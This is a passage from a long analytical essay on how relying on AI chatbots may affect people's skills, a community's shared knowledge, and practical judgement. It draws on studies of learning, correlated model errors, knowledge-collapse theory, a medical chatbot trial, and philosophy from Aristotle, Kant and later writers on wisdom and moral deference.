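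The claim about lingering effects in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* rests on the last session, which only 18 people completed, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Some of them were switching to ChatGPT rather than away from it, so even fewer could show what happens when a regular user has to write alone. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation in *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*. We would also expect weaker connectivity during a task if people had handed over part of it, so it doesn't show that they have become less able to do the task. The poor recall is more informative, but someone who let ChatGPT write an essay never had much of it in memory.

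Surveys can cover more people but rely on what they say. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 office and professional workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more, according to PPC Land's *Study reveals complex shift in workplace critical thinking due to AI tools*. These are correlations between self-reports, so they can't show whether trust in AI made anyone think less. The workers also said they were thinking about different things, such as checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work. That may be a good use of freed attention, but the survey didn't test whether their work or skills improved.

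People's reports about their own learning can be accurate or badly wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, and they had. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who hadn't been allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25 points, about five times the real effect. Students who had used it guessed about 4 points, which was close.

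### Skills that people already have

Most of these experiments involved people learning something new, so they are better evidence about skills that fail to develop than about skills that fade. An experienced programmer who lets a model write routine code might lose very little, or might slowly get worse at spotting errors. To find out, researchers would have to retest the same people over several years, without letting them use AI during the tests.

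Some early signs of harm have appeared in real use. *PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of doctors who perform endoscopies. Its results were consistent with a loss of skill after the doctors began to use AI routinely. That AI wasn't a chatbot, and neither study randomly assigned people to use AI, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

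*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the evidence is so limited. AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people can do alone. Controlled experiments can measure that, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. The paper argues that if AI were already eroding learning at scale, the data people now collect might not show it. It does not conclude that this is happening.

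## What happens to shared knowledge when many people consult the same few models?

A group can make worse decisions when its members all consult the same model, even if none of them loses any skill and the model makes each of them more accurate.

Suppose three doctors vote on whether the woman's father is fit for surgery. Each doctor is right 80% of the time, a model is right 85% of the time, and all their errors are independent. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the majority is right when all three are right (*p*³) or exactly two are (3*p*²(1 - *p*)). This adds up to

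3*p*² - 2*p*³,

or 90% for the three doctors. The table shows what happens if some of them copy the model instead.

| Doctors who copy the model | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 91% |
| Two or three | 85% |

Any doctor who copies the model becomes more accurate, and the first to do so also makes the group more accurate. But once a second doctor copies it, those two always form a majority, so the group can only be as accurate as the model.

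Under *Condorcet's jury theorem*, from 1785, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. The majority of nine independent doctors who are each right 80% of the time would be right 98% of the time, so copying a model would make the group more accurate only if the model were right more often than that. Real doctors read the same textbooks and share some errors, so their majority would be right less often. On questions that a model almost always gets right, the group loses little accuracy by copying it.

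### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often make the same mistakes, so the doctors might keep only some of their independence if they consulted three different models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, although that baseline is too low if some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

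Models can also be weak on the same subject. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* When the models had to answer questions in their own words, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. They may have made different mistakes, but someone who switched between them would still have got unreliable answers.

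We can express the overlap between models' errors as an effective number of independent votes. For *n* voters, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between one voter's being right and another's. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek when they made predictions about shares. Their three votes were therefore worth 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model, when independent votes would have given 64.9%. Overlap isn't always this extreme. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that graded other models' work were worth about 2.2 independent votes, but the panel still did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

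Shared errors can also leave people without an alternative. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, but a good candidate whom one model underrates is likely to do badly with the others too.

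### Fewer questions in public

Models learn from what people publish, and people may publish less when they can ask a model instead. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer benefits mainly from getting the program to work, while posting the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, mostly helps others.

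Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release, according to a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the decline has continued. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

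These figures don't show that programmers know less. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages, where the public can't read it. The site may also have already answered many of the missing questions. But models need someone to publish new findings. The chatbots that corrected themselves in Full Fact's trial often did so by citing articles that Full Fact's staff had written.

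### How better AI could reduce total knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues turn this concern into a mathematical theory. In their theory, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. They assume that the second kind is worthless without the first. Each generation then goes through the same steps:

1. People inherit the general knowledge that earlier generations in their community pooled.
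2. Each person decides how much effort to put into learning. The effort teaches them about their own case and adds slightly to general knowledge, but they ignore the second benefit because it goes to other people.
3. AI gives each person advice about their own case. The better this advice is, the less they gain from learning and the less effort they make.
4. The community pools what people have learned, and some general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

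More accurate AI therefore improves decisions today but leaves later generations with less general knowledge. That knowledge could shrink or disappear entirely, depending on how much people reduce their effort to learn when the reward for learning falls. Economists call this responsiveness the *elasticity* of effort. If the elasticity is 4, a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%.

The critical elasticity in the theory is 4. When general knowledge is already scarce and the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. The reward for learning falls to about 71% (one divided by the square root of two), since knowing your own case is less useful when you understand less in general. With an elasticity of 4, this lower reward cuts people's effort to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the stock. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a half, so the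 stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

Below 4, more accurate AI reduces the community's general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Above 4, a community that starts with less general knowledge than a tipping point eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point until, beyond some level of accuracy, every community ends up with none. Acemoglu and colleagues call this *knowledge collapse*. Both below and above 4, they find that sufficiently accurate AI makes people worse off in the long run.

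An elasticity above 4 would be a very strong response, since halving the reward would cut effort by more than 93%. Kallel and El Louadi note that nobody has measured the real value, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that compulsory training, as in medicine, makes effort less elastic. People may also use the time they save for other work that adds to public knowledge. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the theory has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. If some people learned for pleasure, for example, they would keep adding to general knowledge even when AI gave them excellent advice.

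### Do rare claims disappear?

Shared knowledge can also become narrower. A model trained to predict likely text will tend to repeat common claims and leave out rare ones. If people publish its answers, later models may learn from text in which the rare claims are rarer still. Suppose 10% of texts about a drug mention an unusual side effect, and models write half of all new texts. If people mention the side effect as often as the latest texts do, and models mention it half as often, the share falls to 7.5% after one round of new texts and about 2.4% after five. These rates are invented, but Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare material. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent US news articles.

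In autumn 2026, press reports warned that chatbots give people a narrower range of information than a web search. The warning was based on *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), in which Wright, Masud and colleagues gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. They split the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated an effective number of different claims. A source that contains four claims equally often scores 4. If one claim accounts for 85% of the occurrences and the other three for 5% each, the score is only 1.8.

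The top Google results scored 3,110 on average, and GPT-5, the most diverse model, scored 2,621, so search was 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reported that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%.

Some other results in the same study are more encouraging. Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge were already collapsing, and models gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages. The search score also combines up to 40 pages per topic, far more than most people read, and some of the extra claims may be false. However, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the models' English answers about local topics reflected the English Wikipedia significantly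 more than the local-language one.

Different models also give similar answers. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

### Who still knows the reasons?

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that relying on models can lower a community's standards for justifying beliefs, even if the models are reliable. Hila distinguishes "reflective" justification, where people understand why a claim is true, from justification that comes only from using a reliable source. A community needs both, because someone has to work out the reasons before a source can pass on the result. In Hila's view, models pass on claims that people have already justified, but don't understand the reasons themselves. The more reliable models become, the less people gain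 from working out the reasons. As more people stop doing so, fewer can judge whether a claim deserves acceptance, and the community's standards decline. Hila thinks people would then become worse at their professional and civic duties.

Hardwig's argument suggests in reply that a chain of reliance has to end with people who hold the evidence, but it needs few such people. A few hundred pharmacologists can justify what millions believe about paracetamol, so it may not matter much if patients never learn the reasons. It would matter if pharmacologists also stopped checking those reasons, and the experiments in which students learned less with a model give some reason to worry about future specialists. Hila's view of models is also harder to defend now that models can produce new proofs for a computer to check.

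There is little good evidence on whether chatbots are reducing trust in specialists. A survey by Use.AI, an AI vendor, found that 64% of people felt confident challenging professional advice after checking it with AI, according to TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals*. TechSpot's *AI is driving an "expertise recession"* (2026) uses the survey's name for this trend. But someone who challenges a doctor may still trust doctors in general, and may be right that the doctor made a mistake.

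### What a shared source can add

Correlated error is a disadvantage only where people would otherwise have had independent opinions. Some of the people who asked Claude for guidance couldn't reach or afford a professional, so the model may have given them expertise without replacing anyone else's. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which customer-support workers solved problems faster with a language model, and the less experienced workers gained the most.

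A shared source can also be easier to correct. If 100 pharmacists misremember a dose, someone has to correct each of them, whereas a company can correct its model for every user. But someone with an independent source, such as the drug's leaflet, has to notice the mistake first, and until the company corrects it, the model can mislead every user.

The strongest reason to doubt that knowledge will collapse is that AI can make discoveries. Acemoglu and colleagues mention its contributions to protein design and to mathematics, where computers can check proofs. When they add AI-generated knowledge to their theory, general knowledge no longer falls to zero. More accurate AI advice still reduces general knowledge, but their calculation assumes that the amount AI discovers stays the same as its advice improves. If the same technical advances improve both, total knowledge could grow even as people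 contribute less. This seems more likely in mathematics than in medicine, where a new treatment still has to go through trials.

### Protecting the common stock

The most drastic proposal, based on a theory by Acemoglu and colleagues, is to permanently cap the accuracy of AI advice if it would otherwise become too accurate. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, a temporary ban would come first. The cap would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice today to protect future knowledge, and the case for it depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi consider the cap politically infeasible.

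In the same theory, more effective sharing of what people learn always makes them better off. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) lists public forums, professional networks and open repositories as ways to improve sharing. A related theoretical paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), favours several specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data. It finds that replacing them with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

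Marchal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, propose safeguards for AI systems and the institutions around them. They want developers to show that a system is competent, make its claims open to testing and refutation, and train it to behave with intellectual virtue. They also call for technical records of where information came from. These records could show that ten articles that seem to confirm one another all came from the same model. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. Hila would add guidelines for individual users, standards within institutions and, where necessary, legal limits.

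Groups can protect their independence without new laws or technology. The three doctors could each record a vote before any of them consults the model, then discuss the cases where its answer differs from their votes.

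## What do judgement and wisdom need beyond information?

Suppose the chatbot correctly answers every medical question the woman asks about her father's operation. The figures below are invented, but she could plausibly find similar real ones.

- Without the operation, men in his condition live for another 24 months on average, at home.
- With it, 10% die during surgery or soon afterwards.
- Another 50% recover well and live for 40 more months at home.
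- The remaining 40% also live for 40 more months, but in a care home.

The operation raises average survival from 24 months to 36 (90% of 40), so it may look like the obvious choice. But her father values his independence. If a month in a care home is worth only a fraction *w* of a month at home to him, the operation gives him the equivalent of

0.5 × 40 + 0.4 × 40 × *w* = 20 + 16*w*

months at home, compared with 24 without it. By this measure he should have the operation only if *w* is greater than 0.25. If he thinks a month in care is half as good as a month at home, the operation is worth 28 months. If he thinks it is a tenth as good, the operation is worth 21.6 months, and he should refuse.

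Surgical statistics can't supply *w*. The woman could ask her father, but he may never have thought about it. People who become disabled often rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect, so he might also give a low figure today and a higher one after a year in the home. A model can report that research, but the research doesn't settle whether she should go by what he wants now or by what he would probably come to think.

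The calculation also leaves out things he might care about more than the average. If his granddaughter is getting married in six weeks, he may refuse to risk dying before then. The most important facts would then be how long he can safely wait and how soon after surgery he could travel, and neither is on the list. The woman would think to ask about them only if she already saw that the wedding mattered. She might also learn more by asking whether other treatment could keep him at home for longer, or by asking him what he is afraid of, than by asking whether he should have the operation.

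She also has to decide when to stop inquiring. Suppose her father settles on a *w* of one half, and the surgeon offers another scan, which might show that his risk of dying is 12% rather than 10%. If the survivors still split five to four between home and care, the risk would have to exceed about 23% for refusing to be the better choice. The scan couldn't change the decision, so it isn't worth a delay. But she can't rely on this method to decide when to stop in general, because she would first have to estimate what further inquiry might reveal, and decide how long to spend on that estimate.

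Someone must also take responsibility for the choice. If her father understands the options, the decision is normally his, and she can only help him make it. If he doesn't, she and her brother may have to decide for him and justify the decision to each other. The surgeon is responsible for the advice and the surgery. A chatbot could draft the family's explanation but, as Sparrow and Flenady point out, it can't take responsibility for it.

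### Knowing what to tell the chatbot

Even getting the facts takes some judgement, because the woman has to decide which details about her father to type. A randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, shows how much can go wrong at this stage. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in written medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

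The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage. The control group's figure comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 91% to 99% |
| Model talks to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant gives a final answer after using the model | Less than 35% |
| Control group gives a final answer | 47% |

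People with a model did worse at naming conditions than people without one. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and roughly 43% of all participants picked the right option. The models could help less with that choice, since they were right only 56% of the time on average, even when given the whole scenario.

The exchange broke down in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. When a model worked alone, doctors had already written down the details that mattered, so it didn't have to find them out. A doctor taking a history asks about symptoms the patient didn't know were important.

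Information also got lost between the models' replies and participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct 39% of the time, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Inconsistent advice from the models was part of the problem. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

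The participants were acting out a scenario for £2.25, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or less clearly out of fear. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. When they had models play the patients instead, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results did not predict how well real people did on the same scenarios.

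Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this comparison with the leading models of late 2026, though several studies come close. Veeva's registry entry *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a trial with 6,360 people in China that compared the DeepSeek chatbot with search engines. The trial has finished, but its results don't seem to be public. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study that Google offered to 5,960 American users of its health app. People who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used an ordinary chatbot. The study had no group without a chatbot, and people who feel prepared may still not ask the right questions.

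Another approach is to have the chatbot ask the questions. In a clinic study reported in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This study had no comparison group either. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomly assigned patients to have access to a chatbot or not. Access made no material difference to whether patients kept appointments, bought their medication or completed tests. Patients with access were less satisfied and said they were less likely to follow medical advice.

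### Aristotle on practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes kinds of thinking that the decision about the operation combines. *Scientific knowledge* is about things that cannot be otherwise, and a teacher can pass it on by demonstration, as in geometry. *Craft* is a reasoned ability to make something. *Practical wisdom* is a reasoned ability to act well in matters that are good or bad for people.

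The survival figures are general, as scientific knowledge is, but they hold only for the most part, so they aren't scientific knowledge in this strict sense. The surgeon's skill is a craft, which aims at a result separate from the work itself. A surgeon can have this skill without knowing whether the result will be good for this patient. Plato had made a similar point in the *Gorgias* about a ship's captain, who brings the passengers safely to harbour but can't tell which of them would have been better off drowning. Aristotle also uses deliberate mistakes to separate craft from practical wisdom. A surgeon who ties a bad knot on purpose, perhaps to show students what to avoid, is no worse a surgeon for it, but someone who deliberately chooses badly about how to live shows a lack of practical wisdom.

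Practical wisdom also requires a grasp of particulars. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, is less use to a patient than someone who only knows that chicken is healthy. The woman may know that frail patients recover slowly without seeing that her father, who still carries his own shopping but has stopped cooking, is becoming frail. Aristotle thinks young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because gaining experience of particulars takes time.

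Practical wisdom requires good aims as well as skill at finding what works. Aristotle calls the skill alone *cleverness*, and thinks a bad person can have it. A nephew who hopes to inherit, for example, might be very good at judging which facts would frighten the old man out of surgery. In Aristotle's view, good aims come from a good character, and nobody can have a fully good character without practical wisdom. This need not be circular, because the two could develop together, much as a child learns to share before understanding why, and then shares more sensibly as the understanding grows.

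A more serious complaint is that the theory gives little guidance. If the right choice is the one a practically wise person would make, the woman still has to find out what that is. Aristotle would probably agree, since he warns that ethics doesn't allow the precision of mathematics. He does offer one piece of advice relevant to her, which is to listen to the opinions of experienced older people even when they can't prove them, because experience has taught them to see correctly.

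### Can rules tell you how to apply rules?

A hospital could try to replace some of this experience with written rules. It might tell surgeons not to operate on patients who are too frail. Someone then has to decide whether the father is too frail, so the hospital adds that a patient is too frail if he scores six or more on a nine-point scale. A score of six means, among other things, that he needs help keeping house. The father washes the dishes but his daughter does the rest, and he had flu last month, so someone still has to decide whether he meets that description. The hospital could write another rule for that, but someone would have to decide how to apply the new rule as well.

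In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant defined judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argued that if this ability consisted of further rules, applying them would require judgement again, and so on without end. He concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but can't learn from instructions. A doctor may know many excellent rules, Kant says, and still stumble when he applies them, because he lacks the talent or hasn't had enough training with examples and real cases.

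The argument shows that judgement isn't a list of rules to look up, because at some point a person has to apply a rule without consulting another one. But it doesn't show that only humans can do this. A calculator adds two numbers without looking up how to apply the rules of addition, because its circuits are built to carry them out. People must also be able to apply some rules this way, or they could never apply any. The regress stops wherever something can respond to cases directly, whatever it is made of. Kant's remark that examples sharpen judgement is even compatible with judgement in a program that learns from examples.

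Such a program doesn't consult a description of its arithmetic to find out how to apply it. A defender of Kant might reply that the program still runs on rules, since the arithmetic determines every step. But the laws of physics also describe what happens in a brain, and we don't conclude that a doctor's judgement is a list of instructions. Kant's wider philosophy ties judgement to self-consciousness, which might exclude machines, but that argument is separate from the regress.

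The regress also doesn't show that judgement beats rules where we have both. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions by experienced clinicians with predictions from simple statistical formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well. Grove and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2000 from 136 studies, in which the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Meehl did describe one kind of case in which a person should overrule the formula, such as when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but he has just broken his leg. But people think they have found such exceptions more often than they really have. A surgeon who thinks a patient is tougher than the figures suggest may have noticed something real, or may be biased by liking him.

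Kant's definition covers only part of what the woman needs. She has no rule that fits her father's situation, so she would have to work out from its details which considerations apply. Kant later called this *reflecting judgement*, in which a person starts from the particular case and looks for the general idea that fits it. This is closer to what she does when she realises that the decision is really about the wedding.

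### Is wisdom a kind of knowledge?

In *What Is Wisdom?* (1999), Sharon Ryan required that a wise person know how to live well and, because of that knowledge, actually live well. Dennis Whitcomb objected to the second requirement in a 2011 chapter, *Wisdom*. He argued that it would be unfair to say a wise person had lost their wisdom if they fell into a deep depression and stopped living well, because you could still go to them for good advice. Whitcomb therefore treats practical wisdom as knowledge of how to live well, whether or not the person manages to use it. He also recognises theoretical wisdom, which is deep knowledge or understanding.

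Ryan later gave up the requirement of knowledge too. Many people we think of as wise lived when the best evidence supported false theories about medicine or the planets, and nobody can know something false. In *Wisdom, Knowledge and Rationality* (2012), she proposed that wise people have justified beliefs about many valuable subjects and about how to live rationally, few unjustified beliefs, a commitment to living rationally, and a sense of their own limits. An ancient doctor whose beliefs were justified but false could therefore be wise. But the requirement of justified beliefs about many subjects seems to exclude a grandmother with no schooling whom the whole village consults.

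Stephen Grimm's *Wisdom* (2015) avoids that problem by requiring knowledge of fewer things. Grimm holds that a wise person knows what is important for well-being, where they stand in relation to it, and a strategy for getting there. The woman's father might know that independence matters to him, that he has already lost some of it, and that a stair lift would protect what is left better than surgery would. Someone who knew only the first would have good values but would not know how to act on them.

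If wisdom is knowledge, it is puzzling that we can't pass it on as easily as the dose of paracetamol. A chatbot can tell a 20-year-old that people near the end of life often care more about being at home than about living longer. The 20-year-old may then know this, as with any fact from a reliable source, without being noticeably wiser. Grimm and Whitcomb could answer that knowing how to live well is partly a skill, like swimming, or that it requires an understanding that nobody gets from a single sentence. Ryan's later theory explains this more easily, because being told something doesn't make anyone committed to acting on it.

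Psychologists have mostly set aside the question of knowledge and studied how people think. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), by a group led by Igor Grossmann, sets out a common model of wisdom that combines *metacognition* with moral aims. Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, which in this model includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. The moral aims include balancing one's own interests against other people's. They serve the same purpose as good character in Aristotle's account, since without them the scheming nephew might count as wise for understanding his uncle's point of view so well.

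This approach has the advantage that researchers can measure it. In an earlier study, Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) asked people in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem, by measures such as whether they recognised how much they didn't know and looked for a compromise. The difference disappeared when they thought about their own problem from an outsider's perspective. Grossmann and Kross named this pattern "Solomon's paradox", after the king who gave others wise advice but managed his own life badly. The finding suggests that the woman should ask herself what she would say if a friend's father were facing the operation.

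It also raises a difficulty for the view that wisdom is knowledge, since people don't lose knowledge when a problem becomes their own. A defender of that view could say that people still have the knowledge but fail to use it, like Whitcomb's depressed adviser. The experiments can't settle this. They measured how people reasoned about imagined problems, not whether they chose well, and someone could consider every point of view, admit to being unsure, and still make a terrible decision.

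### Correct theorems that nobody understands

In mathematics, unlike in the father's case, there is often no doubt about whether an answer is right. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Terence Tao, one of the signatories, posted on his blog. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and that AI companies are pursuing the proxy.

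A solution used to be good evidence of new insight, because people could rarely get one without it. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a model produces the solution directly, the result may be just as true, but it is no longer evidence that anyone has understood anything new. The medallists fear that a large number of results that only establish whether a statement is true or false could "destroy fertile ground", since young mathematicians develop their skills by working on such problems.

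Something similar happened in mathematics without AI. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, recalls that the Fields medallist William Thurston, in a 1994 essay, wanted to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. In that essay, Thurston also described proving results about structures called foliations so quickly that other people left the field. He had answered many of its questions, but few people had learned to think about foliations as he did. In later work, he put more effort into explaining his ideas.

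People can also gain understanding without getting the answer. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are always 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that other powers also lead to a constant difference, which for fourth powers is 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). He didn't prove the theorem, but he learned a lot from the attempt, and a chatbot that had given him a proof would probably have taught him less.

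Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the real goal but expects the objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians could study a model's proof together, as they studied that one. This seems right, but it depends on people still having the time, the training and a reason to do it, which is what the medallists worry about.

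How much understanding matters depends on what someone wants the answer for. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true can use a proof that nobody understands. The father would rather have a surgeon whose patients survive than one who can explain why they do. But he and his daughter need more than a result, because they have to make the choice and live with it.

### Why deferring about right and wrong seems odd

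The choice also has a moral side. The woman may wonder whether it is wrong to press her father to have surgery when part of her reason is that she dreads being without him. If she asked a chatbot and believed its answer simply because the chatbot gave it, many philosophers would think something had gone wrong, even if the answer was correct.

Alison Hills gives an example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows is reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks *moral understanding*, a grasp of why it is wrong. Someone with moral understanding can explain the reasons in her own words, draw the right conclusion from them,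 and do the same in similar cases where the details differ. Eleanor would have to ask again to know what to think about eggs or leather.

Hills argues that this understanding matters both for believing the truth and for acting well. A person who keeps a promise because she sees why it matters deserves more credit than one who keeps it because she was told to. She can also justify her choice to the people it affects. Hills concludes that people who can think through a moral question have strong reasons not to defer to others on it. They can still ask for advice, as long as they consider it rather than simply adopt it.

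In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), Robert Howell imagines an app that answers any moral question typed into it. Even if the app is never wrong, relying on it seems to leave something out. Howell thinks this is because a good person's moral beliefs fit with her feelings and habits, and a belief she took from the app may not. For example, a daughter who learns from the app that she should stop pressing her father may stop but still resent him.

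Paulina Sliwa replies in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people regularly ask one another for moral help, often sensibly. Someone who suspects that her interests are distorting her view has good reason to trust a friend with nothing at stake. The woman is in that position. Eleanor's case may seem odd mainly because her question is so large and so disputed that one friend's word shouldn't settle it.

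David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if you are more likely to wrong someone by following your own judgement than by following another person's, you should defer, because it is unfair to make others bear the risk. If you are right in 70% of hard cases and your adviser is right in 90%, deciding for yourself means that other people suffer from 20 more mistakes in every 100 cases so that you can have moral understanding. Hills's reasons for not deferring look weak against a difference that large. They are stronger when little is at stake for others, or when you can act on the advice now and work out the reasons later.

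Enoch's argument assumes that you can tell who judges better. You often can with factual questions, as when the woman compares a chatbot's doses with the leaflet. There is no similar reference for moral questions, so she has to judge at least some of them herself to find out whether an adviser judges them well, and a person with poor moral judgement may pick a poor adviser. But she can still notice whether the adviser has an interest in the answer, has got the facts right and has considered everyone involved.

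Even a trustworthy answer might not prepare her for the conversation with her father. If he asks why she wants him to have the operation and she says the chatbot recommended it, he can't tell whether he shares the reasons. If she can say she thinks he would hate the first few months but be glad of the two summers after them, he can tell her she is wrong about the summers.

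## Can a language model exercise judgement on your behalf?

The woman could tell a chatbot everything she knows about her father, including the wedding, the clinic letter and his dread of care homes, and ask whether he should have the operation. It would probably give her a clear recommendation with plausible reasons. Some philosophers hold that the recommendation could never be a judgement, because judging requires a stake in the world that a program doesn't have. Some psychologists and computer scientists think models judge badly now but developers could build ones that judge well. Others think models are already good enough at some kinds of judgement to be useful.

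A model might lack judgement and still give useful advice, just as Meehl's formulas predicted well without any.

### Does a judge need a stake in the world?

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished *reckoning* from *judgment* in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation in a broad sense, including recognising faces and predicting text. Judgment is careful thought by someone committed to understanding the world accurately and acting responsibly in it.

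Reckoning works on representations, such as a patient's record, while judgment must also be true to what they represent. Suppose the father's record says he can't walk, and he walks into the surgery carrying his shopping. The doctor rejects the record because she cares about the man himself. A program that received both facts might notice the contradiction too, but on Smith's view it wouldn't matter to the program which was true. Smith took up a complaint by the philosopher John Haugeland that computers "don't give a damn". Smith's argument covers existing AI and the proposals he knew of, so it doesn't show that no machine could ever judge.

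Shannon Vallor compares models to mirrors in *The AI Mirror* (2024). A model can reflect what people have written about grief without having lost anybody, just as a mirror can show a face without containing one. In earlier work, Vallor warned of "moral deskilling". People become practically wise by making choices, so they may stop developing that wisdom if machines choose for them, however well the machines choose.

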